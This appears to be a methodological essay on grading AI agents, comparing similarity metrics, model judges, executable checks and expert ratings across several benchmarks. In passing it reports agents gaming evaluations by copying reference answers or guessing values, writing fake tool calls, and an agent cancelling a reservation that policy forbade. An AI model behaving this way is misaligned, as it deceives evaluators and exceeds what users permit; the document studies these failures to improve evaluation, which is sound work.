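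Long texts can exceed a metric's input limit. *FindLink* (2026), a benchmark on assessing connections between scientific findings, runs BERTScore with a limit of 512 tokens, and SciBERT has the same limit. One AnaBench task requires an analysis of about 902 tokens, so the metric would ignore more than 40% of it unless the software splits the text into parts. *FindLink* also converts answers from JSON, a data format, into a common readable form before scoring them, which keeps field names and brackets from counting as matches. An evaluator could strip LaTeX commands for the same reason.

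Examples from AnaBench suggest that the rule average is a poor measure of a single analysis's quality. The failed analysis of the Shapley value, which quoted its percentages correctly but drew a bad conclusion, scored 11.28%. Two other analyses that Guo and colleagues present as failures, one for its depth and one for its objective, scored 31.24% and 31.45%. Both scores are higher than the average of every system the team tested without fine-tuning.

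Another experiment supports this. The team sampled ten analyses per task from Qwen3-VL-4B and kept the one with the highest rule average, which raised the model's overall score only from 26.76% to 27.03%. The best of ten independent samples typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so scores for different attempts at the same task must have varied by only about 0.2 points. Either the ten analyses were nearly identical, or the metrics are barely sensitive to the differences between them.

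A high score can also come from copying. AnaBench takes its references word for word from published papers, and Anagent, the same team's four-agent system, has tools that fetch papers and extract sections from them. An agent that found the source paper could reproduce the reference and score close to 100%.

The paper's example of a good analysis has a rule average of 72.41%. It includes a draft that opens with a section heading, announces that "we will prove" a theorem, and stops partway through the proof. This draft reads more like the source paper than an analysis of its figure, although the score may belong to a later draft. Evaluators should block access to the source paper, or at least search the agent's logs for it.

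### How the two rankings compare

Guo and colleagues applied both kinds of grading to 20 systems. The table shows 18 of them: six open models working alone as baselines, the same six running Anagent, and six more running Anagent after fine-tuning on authors' analyses. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, and the rule averages for Anagent are from runs without a worked example in the prompt.

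| Model | Alone: rules (%) | Alone: judge (%) | Anagent: rules (%) | Anagent: judge (%) | Fine-tuned: rules (%) | Fine-tuned: judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5, 4B | 26.58 | 51.70 | 28.31 | 54.17 | 35.39 | 62.03 |
| InternVL-3.5, 8B | 27.34 | 56.83 | 29.31 | 59.97 | 36.62 | 67.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 26.59 | 50.68 | 28.55 | 52.66 | 34.12 | 62.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 27.31 | 56.87 | 29.06 | 59.33 | 35.98 | 67.27 |
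| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 26.76 | 53.50 | 28.73 | 56.07 | 36.02 | 63.47 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 27.44 | 57.77 | 29.88 | 61.70 | 38.25 | 68.87 |

The last two systems added reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 35.39% with rule-based scoring and 65.50% with the judge, and Qwen3-VL-4B reached 36.95% with rule-based scoring and 66.97% with the judge.

The paper gives no rank correlation, but one is easy to calculate from the published scores. The six baselines rank as follows, with 1 as the lowest.

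| Model | Rank by rules | Rank by judge | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5, 4B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| InternVL-3.5, 8B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) = 0.89. Of the 15 pairs of models, the two graders order 13 the same way and 2 differently, so Kendall's tau is (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.73. The rules' scores in the two reversed pairs differ by only 0.01 and 0.03 points.

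These correlations are high, but they rest on six systems whose rule averages span only 0.86 points. They also mostly reflect model size. Both graders rank all three larger models above all three smaller ones, which accounts for 9 of the 13 agreements. The graders agree on four of the six pairs of similar-sized models. If both graders separated large models from small ones and ordered each group at random, they would agree on at least four of these six pairs 36% of the time.

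Spearman's correlation across all 20 systems is 0.93. But the systems are far from independent, because they are six models at different stages of development and fine-tuning greatly raises both scores.

Although the rule-based and judge scores have a correlation of 0.93, they support opposite choices for someone deciding between a larger model and a more elaborate agent. The rule-based metrics rank every small model running Anagent above every large model working alone, while the judge ranks all the large models higher. The gaps in the judge's scores range from 0.8 to 5.1 points, so the smallest could be noise.

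Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, had the most puzzling rule result, but there is no judge score to compare it with. Working alone, it had a rule average of 25.84%, lower than all six open models, including the one with 3 billion parameters. Yet Guo and colleagues used Gemini to write the preferred plans and critiques for training Anagent, so they evidently considered it stronger for that purpose. Its analyses may have been worse, or they may have described the figures well in words that the original papers did not use. Judging 300 of its analyses would have been more informative than judging another pair of models that the rules already ranked as expected.

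Evidence from outside science suggests a weaker relationship. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tested 32 configurations of systems that continue a story, and compared BERTScore with the average score from three text judges. Spearman's correlation was 0.70 and Pearson's was 0.54. On a common scale from 0 to 10, the judges' scores ranged from 3.30 to 9.39, but BERTScore ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08, so even the lowest BERTScore would look respectable to most readers.

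### What fine-tuning improved

Fine-tuning produces the largest gains in AnaBench, so it is the best test of whether judge scores and similarity metrics rise with the same changes. The next table compares Qwen3-VL-8B alone with the fine-tuned version of Anagent built on it.

| Measure | Alone (%) | Fine-tuned Anagent (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical score | 10.16 | 22.16 | 12.00 |
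| Semantic score | 44.73 | 54.34 | 9.61 |
| Judge: accuracy | 52.83 | 57.17 | 4.34 |
| Judge: completeness | 31.17 | 54.83 | 23.66 |
| Judge: format | 74.17 | 83.83 | 9.66 |
| Judge: clarity | 69.50 | 74.67 | 5.17 |
| Judge: faithfulness | 61.17 | 73.83 | 12.66 |
| Judge: total | 57.77 | 68.87 | 11.10 |

The lexical score and the judge's total rise by nearly the same number of points. In relative terms, the lexical score more than doubles while the judge's total rises by 19%, but this exaggerates the difference because the lexical score starts so low.

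Completeness accounts for 43% of the improvement in the judge's total score, and accuracy accounts for 8%. By the judge's scores, the fine-tuned agent covers much more of what the authors discussed but is only slightly more accurate. With 300 analyses per system, the standard error of a difference on one criterion can be as large as 4 points, so the 4.34-point gain in accuracy is uncertain.

None of the similarity metrics could have shown whether an analysis described the authors' points correctly. An analysis that mentions more of those points will usually contain more of the authors' words, even if it gets the points wrong.

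Fine-tuning should raise the similarity scores even if the model gets no better at reading figures, because it trains the model to make the authors' exact words more probable. BLEU, the metric most sensitive to exact phrasing, rose from 3.02% to 16.47% and contributed more than any other metric to the gain in the rule average.

Guo and colleagues also used the metrics in other parts of training. In reinforcement learning, the reward for the agent that writes the analysis depended partly on the SciBERT similarity between its text and the reference. To train the planning and critique agents, the team kept Gemini's plans and critiques as preferred examples only if they raised the rule averages. A rise in those averages therefore partly reflects training that worked as designed, and is weaker evidence that the analyses improved.

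There is no clear sign that the writing agent learned to raise only its SciBERT score. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-4B's SciBERT score by 1.94 points, its largest gain on any similarity metric, but raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's by only 0.13 points, its smallest. The judge's total scores for the two models rose by 3.5 and 3.1 points respectively, with completeness again improving the most.

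### Why the agreement is weak evidence

The judge and the metrics both compare the analysis with the same reference, so their scores are not independent. If an agent makes a correct observation that the reference doesn't include, the extra words lower its similarity score, and the judge may count the observation as a hallucination. The two results then appear to confirm each other.

Anagent's critic works from the judge's criteria, so it could raise the judge's scores even if a scientist would see less improvement, just as fine-tuning on the authors' text raises the similarity scores.

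One way to test this is to have the judge grade accuracy again from the figure and caption, without the reference. If those grades still rise with the similarity scores, the shared reference cannot fully explain the agreement. If they don't, the original agreement may have come mostly from the reference, or the judge may be bad at reading figures.

Agreement between two automatic graders does not show that either measures quality. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), for example, neither model judges nor measures of textual distance came close to matching experts' ratings of research ideas.

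### Agreement on single analyses

Guo and colleagues report consistent trends across systems but do not report a correlation across individual analyses. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark on applying German law to cases, does report such a correlation. It is text-only and outside science, but its outputs are also long arguments that can reach a good answer in different words. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric and a model judge's score for three sets of model-written answers.

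| Metric | Benchathon (180 answers) | ZJS (6,959 answers) | Doctrinal Principles (6,365 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The same metric can correlate moderately with judge scores on one set and very weakly on another. A linear relationship with ROUGE accounts for 48% of the variation in judge scores on the first set and 6% on the third (these are the squared correlations). BERTScore, which is meant to capture meaning, correlated less strongly with judge scores than ROUGE did on two of the three sets, and its correlation was only 0.01 higher on the other.

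An evaluator should therefore measure the relationship on their own tasks. For AnaBench, this would require almost no extra spending, because the team has already paid for the judgments and the metrics can score the same analyses in minutes. It would also fix a flaw in the current comparison, where the rule averages include many analyses that the judge never graded.

Evaluators should calculate the correlation between judge scores and similarity metrics separately for each system. Fine-tuned systems score higher on both, so pooling the outputs of all systems would produce a positive correlation even if the two were uncorrelated within each system. If long analyses also score well on both, evaluators should check whether the correlation holds among analyses of about the same length.

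The analyses where judge scores and similarity metrics differ most are also worth reading. Those with high similarity but low judge scores may contain reversed trends or swapped names that the judge detected. When similarity is low but the judge score is high, the analysis may be a good answer worded differently from the reference, or it may contain fluent mistakes that the judge missed. Reading about 25 analyses of each kind should show which explanation is more common.

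A small experiment can test the judge's sensitivity to factual errors more directly. The evaluator takes 50 reference analyses, reverses one trend or swaps two method names in each, and has the judge grade the altered versions against the originals. The similarity scores will hardly change. If the judge's accuracy grades hardly change either, the judge may be responding to shared wording, much as the metrics do.

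Similarity metrics also lack a natural ceiling. Experts scored the authors' own analyses at 93.78% on the judge's rubric, but nobody knows what rule average a second expert would get for independently describing the same figures. It could be 40% or lower. Asking an expert to write new analyses of 50 figures would provide a benchmark for interpreting a system's score of 27% or 38%.

### Image metrics

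Image similarity metrics compare pixels or visual features instead of words. Ai and colleagues use three such metrics in their visualization benchmark.

**PSNR**, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is based on the mean squared error (MSE) between corresponding pixels. If MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, then:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

The result is in decibels, and higher is better. A typical pixel error of 10% of the full range gives 20 decibels, and an error of 1% gives 40.

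**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. If m₁ and m₂ are the windows' average brightnesses, s₁² and s₂² their variances, s₁₂ their covariance, and c and d small constants that prevent division by zero, then:

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c)(2s₁₂ + d) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c)(s₁² + s₂² + d))

The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

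**LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal representations of them. Its weights were tuned to match people's judgments of which images look alike. Identical images score 0, so lower is better.

All three metrics need a reference picture made under the same conditions. Ai and colleagues use them only for tasks in ParaView, a visualization program where they can control the camera, lighting and background. They compare each result with the reference from the front, from the side and diagonally, then average the scores from the three views.

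A large plain background can hide a serious failure from image similarity metrics such as SSIM. Suppose a reference shows a small molecule that covers 10% of a white image, and an agent saves a blank white image. SSIM is close to 0.9 even though the molecule is missing, because every window that contains only background matches perfectly. Cropping both images to the region around the object would reduce this effect. Conversely, drawing the right object slightly to one side can produce a large pixel error even though the shift has no scientific importance.

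### Image scores and unfinished tasks

Ai and colleagues account for unfinished tasks by multiplying the average PSNR and SSIM by r, the share of tasks that the agent completed. If the agent completes half the tasks, an average SSIM of 0.90 becomes 0.45. Lower LPIPS is better, so they use 1 − r × (1 − LPIPS) for that metric, which changes an average of 0.10 to 0.55 in the same case.

Multiplying the average score by the completion rate works well for SSIM, where an unfinished task in effect counts as zero. A scaled PSNR is harder to interpret because decibels are logarithmic. An agent that averages 24 decibels on half the tasks gets a scaled score of 12, the same as an agent that completes every task with a mean squared error about 16 times as large.

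The team tested two specialized agents on the ParaView tasks. ChatVis writes scripts for the program, and ParaView-MCP operates it through predefined tools. The team also tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The overall score in this table depends mainly on grades from a multimodal judge, Claude Opus 4.6, but also includes rule-based checks and efficiency.

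| Agent and model | Tasks completed (%) | Overall score | Scaled PSNR | Scaled SSIM | Scaled LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.92 | 62.57 | 20.99 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 95.14 | 60.17 | 21.27 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| ChatVis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.17 | 37.37 | 10.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ChatVis, GPT-5.2 | 44.44 | 30.77 | 9.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| ParaView-MCP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.47 | 26.43 | 12.00 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
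| ParaView-MCP, GPT-5.2 | 46.53 | 24.63 | 9.36 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Ai and colleagues call the image metrics consistent with the judge-based results. The two sets of scores agree on the main finding, that the two coding agents are far ahead, but agree less on the order of the specialized agents. ParaView-MCP with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is fifth by overall score but third by all three image metrics. Its PSNR varied a lot over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.96, so its lead over ChatVis on that metric could easily be chance.

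Most of the agreement comes from the completion rate. Dividing each agent's scaled SSIM by the share of tasks it completed gives a rough estimate of its average SSIM on finished tasks, which is between about 0.92 and 1.01 for all six agents. (SSIM cannot exceed 1, so the share used for scaling must differ slightly from the completion rate in the table.) By this metric, the weakest agent's finished pictures resemble their references about as closely as the strongest agent's do. The scaled scores differ because some agents finished about half as many tasks as others.

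The overall scores follow a different pattern after the same adjustment. ChatVis averages about 69 points per completed task with either model, the coding agents about 63 or 64, and ParaView-MCP only 49 to 53. Part of ChatVis's lead may come from efficiency, since it used far fewer tokens than the others. These are rough estimates, but they don't show SSIM and the judge agreeing about the quality of finished pictures. An evaluator should report completion separately and compare the graders only on tasks that every agent finished.

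A judge with a rubric can also show what went wrong. One task asked for a coloured 3D surface on the left and a histogram of its values on the right, in the same colours. In one example, GPT-5.2 gave Codex 10 out of 10 for the layout but 4 for the histogram and 5 for matching the colours. A single similarity score for the whole picture would combine these results, and a wrong histogram might lower it less than a harmless change in the camera angle.

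Code similarity is even less useful, since the CodeBERT metric that Ai and colleagues dropped missed small differences that determine whether a script works. One of their tasks, for example, requires the agent to load a lobster scan measuring 301 × 324 × 56 points. A script with 65 in place of 56 would be almost identical to the correct one, but it would misread the file or fail to load it. A script that produces the right picture with different commands could look much less like the reference.

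## Comparing judge verdicts with executable checks

Executable checks test an agent's code or data directly, while a judge usually has to infer from the code, the log or the agent's account whether the work succeeded. Grading the same outputs both ways can show whether a judge can tell correct work from work that only looks correct.

Most studies that compare judge verdicts with executable checks use text-only judges, and few involve scientific figures. A judge that sees a plot could notice an empty panel or a curve that contradicts the text. But it couldn't tell that an analysis script had counted some rows twice before averaging them, because the plot would look normal. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge read screenshots from agents that operate desktop software, and its verdict matched the human one on 95 of 120 tasks. A script that inspected the software's state afterwards matched the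 human verdict on 113.

### How an executable check works

In *DataClawEval*, Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 100 data-engineering tasks from companies' production code. In one task, an agent receives a raw advertising log. It must select the valid records from one hour, count the records and the distinct devices for each version of the advertising software, and write the results to a five-column table. A script then grades the work in several steps:

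1. Confirm that the program runs and produces a table.
2. Compare the table's schema (its name, columns and data types) with the required one.
3. Match its rows with the expected rows, looking for missing and extra ones.
4. Compare the numbers and labels in those rows with the known answer.
5. Add up the points.

In the advertising task, 15 of the 100 points are for a program that runs, 10 for the schema, 15 for the rows and 15 for the counts. The remaining 45 are for details such as filtering the log correctly.

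Meng and colleagues also tested each script on a correct program and a faulty one. Experts made the faulty version by adding mistakes that did not stop the correct program from running, and the team revised the input data until the two programs gave different results. The script had to give the correct program full marks and the faulty one a lower score. Experts also reviewed whether the scripts were fair to other correct solutions, but testing a script on two programs cannot show that it accepts all of them.

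It is harder for a judge to agree with an executable check than with a similarity metric, because the metric barely responds to small but decisive errors. For example, an agent might count every record when it should count each device once. Its table would still have the right columns and believable numbers, so the judge would have to work out what the code does to the data to agree with the check.

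### Two judges against the scripts

Meng and colleagues had two models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 100 tasks, three times each. The judges received each task's marking scheme but did not run the code.

| Engine | Tasks | Script | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 20 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| PySpark | 20 | 83.8 | 87.9 | 89.6 |
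| PrestoSQL | 12 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 87.5 |
| HiveSQL | 28 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| FlinkSQL | 20 | 67.0 | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| All | 100 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 84.4 |

Both judges' verdicts were too favorable on average for every engine (the software that processes the data). HiveSQL accounts for about half of the total excess.

The judges' average scores on FlinkSQL are fairly close to the script's, but some of their scores for single outputs are far off. FlinkSQL processes continuous streams of events, and the judges read the queries without seeing them run. They gave about 17 to a program that the script scored at 92, and about 90 to two programs that the script scored at 17. These errors mostly cancel in the average, so system-level scores don't reveal them.

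Some of the low script scores may instead come from runs that ended before a correct query had produced any output. In the one streaming task whose marking scheme the paper prints, a program with no output gets zero for everything except its working process. That task groups events into ten-minute windows, so a correct program may print nothing for several minutes. Only the logs would show how often runs ended too early.

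The judges also scored the same output differently when they graded it repeatedly. The standard deviation of an output's scores averaged 6.35 points for GLM and 1.99 for DeepSeek. In GLM's worst case it exceeded 55 points on a scale of 0 to 100, so at least one of the three scores must have been near 0 and another near 100.

The judges gave some impossible grades, including 13.3 to 14.5 for a time calculation worth at most 5 points. A script can easily reject grades above the maximum, but not wrong grades within the range, such as the 3.7 to 6.0 out of 20 that the judges gave a data-shuffling step that had earned full marks.

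The experiment by Meng and colleagues supports the claim that a judge reading code cannot replace a script that runs it. Their conclusion that rule-based grading is irreplaceable is broader than this. They did not test a judge that also receives the output table and error messages, which would be a fairer comparison and is easy to set up.

### Did the judges triple the process score?

The scripts grade the product (the output data) separately from the process, which covers how well the agent explored the data, how efficiently it worked and whether it verified its results. The paper states that the judges more than tripled the process score.

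| Score | Script | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 52.1 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Process | 22.2 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Overall | 74.3 | 82.1 | 84.4 |

The script's product and process scores add up to exactly its overall score, so they are probably weighted points, with the product worth perhaps 70 and the process 30. The judges' scores add up to more than 160, so each must be on a scale from 0 to 100. If the script's scores are weighted points, the paper compares numbers on different scales.

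Most tasks do use weights of 70% and 30%. Dividing by those weights gives about 74 for both script scores, which would mean that the judges inflated only the product score. But the paper's appendix contradicts this. It reports that the scripts awarded 46.6% of the marks for exploration and 42.4% for self-verification. In the five marking schemes that the paper prints, these make up 35% and 25% of the process score, and efficiency makes up the other 40%. Even with full marks for efficiency, the process score could not exceed

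0.35 × 46.6 + 0.40 × 100 + 0.25 × 42.4 = 66.9.

The 22.2 weighted points fit under that limit only if process accounts for at least 33% of the weight on average. It accounts for 38% in the five printed schemes. At 38%, the script's scores would be about 58 for process and 84 for product, and the judges would have overrated process by about 17 points and product by about 7.

This estimate is an inference from rounded averages and five example tasks, and the full list of weights could change it, but the process score almost certainly did not triple. The excess of 8 to 10 points in the overall score and the rise in the self-verification mark from 42.4% to more than 80% don't depend on any rescaling. Meng and colleagues attribute the rise in the self-verification mark to judges giving credit for attempts without confirming that they worked.

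### Judging with and without the correct answer

In scientific work, an evaluator often has no known answer to give the judge. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in 321,648 evaluations of plans made by five agents. Each plan was a list of calls to software tools. A rule compared the calls with a verified list, without running them, and scored the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and how much of the request they covered. Six text-only judges graded the same four properties as 0, 0.5 or 1, with and without the verified list.

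Alignment between a judge and the rule is the average of

100 × (1 − |rule score − judge score|).

Alignment fell as the requests became vaguer, and fell about 1.5 times faster when the judges lacked the correct answer. On the hardest requests without an answer, Verma and colleagues report similar alignment for all six judges, between 77% and 82%. They describe this as a ceiling that larger judges cannot overcome.

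Part of this may come from how alignment is calculated. If a judge always gives 1, its alignment equals the agent's average rule score, so an agent whose plans average 0.8 would give that useless judge an alignment of 80%. The prompt without the answer told judges to start from 1, and alignment depended far more on the agent than on the judge. Both fit this explanation.

| Agent | Lowest and highest alignment among six judges (%) |
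|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 69.0–73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9–79.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1–81.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3–84.6 |

Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, which raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents but by at most 1 point for the others. They take this as evidence that task difficulty is the main cause for capable agents. That may be right, but an alignment of 80% is hard to interpret without the score of a judge that passes everything to compare it with.

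Seeing the correct answer helped some judges and hurt others. It lowered average alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because both models penalized harmless differences in the order of calls. In a further test, two judges saw the answer to a different task. On the hardest requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the right answer or the wrong one and 84.6% with none, while QwQ-32B's alignment barely changed.

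Verma and colleagues call Gemini's result pure anchoring, meaning that Gemini stuck too closely to the answer in the prompt, but it seems more likely that the mere presence of an answer made it stricter. A judge that really compared each plan with an unrelated answer should have failed nearly everything, and its alignment should have collapsed. Swapping in a wrong reference is easy, and an evaluator could run the same test with the reference analysis of a figure.

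A human review of 120 plans also found a weakness in the rule. The annotator agreed with the rule on at least 92.5% of grades for three of the properties, but on only 82.5% for arguments, because the rule deducts marks for extra arguments even when the tool accepts them. When given the answer, QwQ-32B agreed most with the rule, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed most with the annotator. A judge chosen for its agreement with a check may therefore repeat the check's mistakes.

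### Consistent verdicts that are often wrong

A judge can be consistent and still disagree with the check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 episodes in which agents handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. A rule compared the final database with the correct one, while GPT-4.1-mini judged each episode from the conversation and the log of tool calls. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the rule only 56.2% of the time. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.07, which is barely better than chance.

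When the judge and the rule disagreed, the judge was nearly always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the rule failed, and failed only 17 that the rule passed. In one of the 929, an agent cancelled a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended politely.

To check the graders, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing any grader's verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all the episodes, Im found that the rule matched the human labels for task correctness 81.8% of the time and the judge matched them 58.4% of the time. Passing every episode would have matched them 56.8% of the time. The rule wrongly failed 11.2% of episodes and wrongly passed 7.0%.

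A stronger judge helped, but more information did not always help. The sample contained 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database and 55 fully correct episodes.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
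| Database rule | 0 | 9 |
| Simple check for an expected change | 0 | 2 |

The simple check tests only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. It does not test whether the change was the right one, so it misses many errors. Still, none of the judges did significantly better than this check on task correctness. A scientific equivalent might test whether an agent altered raw data that it was only supposed to analyse.

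Judges are sometimes stricter than executable checks. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a text judge with a fixed check of whether an agent's tool log supported its answer. The check accepted 20.9% of 1,917 answers and the judge only 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% because both rejected most answers, but kappa was just 0.09. These figures imply that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both, so the check rejected more than half of the answers that the judge accepted. The paper's suggestion that the judge treated passing the check as necessary but not sufficient is therefore unlikely to be right.

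### Credit for work that never happened

In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific fault, judges giving credit for work the agent did not do. They ran 42 models on 233 tasks, some with images, and used a judge for 4,096 of the scores. Fixed rules flagged 182 positive scores that had little supporting evidence, such as scores for runs that wrote no file. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed these and found 143 unsupported.

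| Type | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock loop | 86 | The agent repeated itself until it ran out of room, but still got credit |
| Rubric leakage | 26 | The judge took the answer in its own rubric for the agent's answer |
| Imitation tool call | 20 | The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but ran nothing |
| Unstable output | 7 | The judge gave credit for incomplete or garbled work |
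| Timeout with credit | 4 | The agent ran out of time but still got a positive score |

Rubric leakage is the most worrying judge error for scientific analysis. In one example, a table contained an impossibly large area and a population of 1, and the rubric listed both anomalies. The agent reported no anomalies, but the judge praised it for finding both. A judge given a paper's discussion of a figure could make the same mistake.

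The judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, accepts images, but its published prompt has slots only for the task, the expected behaviour, a summary of the agent's actions and the rubric. Unless the software attached the final files separately, the judge could not directly check whether they existed. Requiring the file to exist before calling the judge would prevent many of these errors.

The 143 cases make up 3.5% of the judged scores. This is a minimum rather than an error rate, because nobody reviewed most of the unflagged scores and the procedure does not check for good work that the judge marked down. Most of the cases, including all 86 deadlock loops, came from small models running locally.

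Experts checked 100 runs and found that the audit halved the judge's average error, from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The audit changed 3.5% of all scores by at most 1 point each, so it could lower the average error across all runs by at most 0.035, which is less than the improvement in this sample. The sample must therefore have contained a larger share of corrected scores than the full set of runs.

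### When the check is wrong

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) found instead that the rules common benchmarks use tended to undercount successes. Experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by agents to complete website tasks from five benchmarks. Treating the rules as the truth would count some of a judge's correct verdicts as errors.

When a strict rule rejects good work, it is usually because its designer anticipated only one form of the answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published results. The task asks for the colour of a line in a plot. The expected answer is "blue", and the rule fails an agent that answers "light blue" or gives the matching colour code. A judge shown the plot could easily accept either answer.

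Numerical results are also hard to check, since two correct analyses can differ slightly because of random sampling or rounding. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate astrophysics papers, has the papers' authors set a tolerance for each value. An agent gets credit for a task only if every value falls within its tolerance.

Designers can test a grading rule before using it. For one set of questions, *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested a rule on correct answers phrased in several ways and on answers designed to fool it. With three stricter conditions added, the rule rejected 31 of the deceptive answers and accepted 16 of 17 correct ones. It rejected the other correct answer because it reads only the first number, so a reply that mentions the sample size before the result could fail.

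Rules can also be too lenient. In CORE-Bench, the answer often appears in the plotting code or an old results file, so an agent can copy it without reproducing anything. Some agents guessed correctly that a p-value would be "<0.05". The rule passes these answers because it checks the value but not where it came from.

### Deciding which grader erred

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) inspected the 45 tasks in the hardest version of CORE-Bench and found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers, grading errors and unsolvable tasks. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts. These faults affected the benchmark's conclusions. Princeton HAL had declared the benchmark solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page after a new agent did far better than earlier ones, especially once a few grades were corrected by hand.

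Nadgir and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious steps in the agents' logs, then reviewed every failed or flagged task themselves. For failures, they checked whether the agent had in fact done the task and given a defensible answer. For passes, they checked whether the agent had skipped the reproduction or calculated the wrong thing. They also checked both groups for answers copied from existing files.

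The same questions work for disagreements between a check and a judge.

| Check | Judge | What to inspect | Which grader erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Rerun the code. Does the task, as written, allow this answer? | The check if it does, the judge if it doesn't |
| Pass | Fail | Find the step that produced the answer. Did the agent calculate it properly? | The judge if it did, the check if the agent copied or guessed it |
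| Same verdict | Same verdict | For a sample, work out the answer independently | Both, if the reference is wrong |

The last row needs review too, because a judge given a wrong reference will often make the same mistake as the check. The reviewer should not know which grader gave which verdict. Some cases will still be hard to decide. Im's two annotators initially agreed on task correctness in only 84% of episodes and settled the rest in a meeting.

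If the check was wrong, the evaluator should fix it and regrade every agent's saved outputs. Regrading only the agent whose failure drew attention would give that agent an unfair advantage.

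## Checking the judge against human experts

A script can't determine whether a picture makes a structure easy to see, or whether an analysis draws a sensible conclusion from its data. Expert opinion is usually the best available standard for these qualities. An evaluator therefore asks experts to grade a sample of outputs and measures how closely the judge's grades match theirs.

### How to run the comparison

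The sample should cover the full range of quality and include outputs from several systems. If nearly every output is good, the scores barely vary, and even a careful judge will have a low correlation with the experts. Obvious failures inflate the correlation. Suppose a judge and an expert grade 90 ordinary plots from 0 to 10, each with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and their scores correlate at 0.50. Adding 10 blank images that both grade 0 raises the correlation to 0.84, although the judge is no better at grading ordinary plots. The evaluator should report the correlation with and without such failures.

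The experts should receive exactly what the judge receives, including the task, the images, any reference and the rubric. They should not see the judge's scores, because people are more likely to agree with a verdict they are shown than to reach it on their own. It is also sensible to hide the names of the systems from them.

At least part of the sample needs grades from several experts. Their agreement with one another should be measured first, because it shows how clear the rubric is and how much agreement to expect from the judge.

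Studies often average the experts' scores before comparing them with the judge's. An average is less noisy than one person's score, so a judge can correlate better with the average than the experts do with each other, without being better than an expert. It is fairer to ask how well one more expert would correlate with the same average. If the experts are equally reliable and any two of them correlate at r, the expected correlation between a new expert and the average of k others is

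r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

The evaluator then calculates how closely the judge agrees with the experts on single items, on each dimension of the rubric, and on the average scores of whole systems. Each dimension needs its own result because pooling them can hide a weakness. For example, a judge may match the experts well on format but badly on accuracy.

The sample also needs to be large enough to estimate the correlation precisely. With 65 independent scores, an observed correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.70 to 0.88. With 200 scores, the interval narrows to about 0.76 to 0.85.

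### Twelve visualization experts

Ai and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They picked 24 tasks to represent the range of their benchmark, and 21 of these tasks required looking at a picture. Twelve experts in scientific visualization graded the results on a website, using the same information and rubrics as the judge. Each expert gave 65 scores from 0 to 10.

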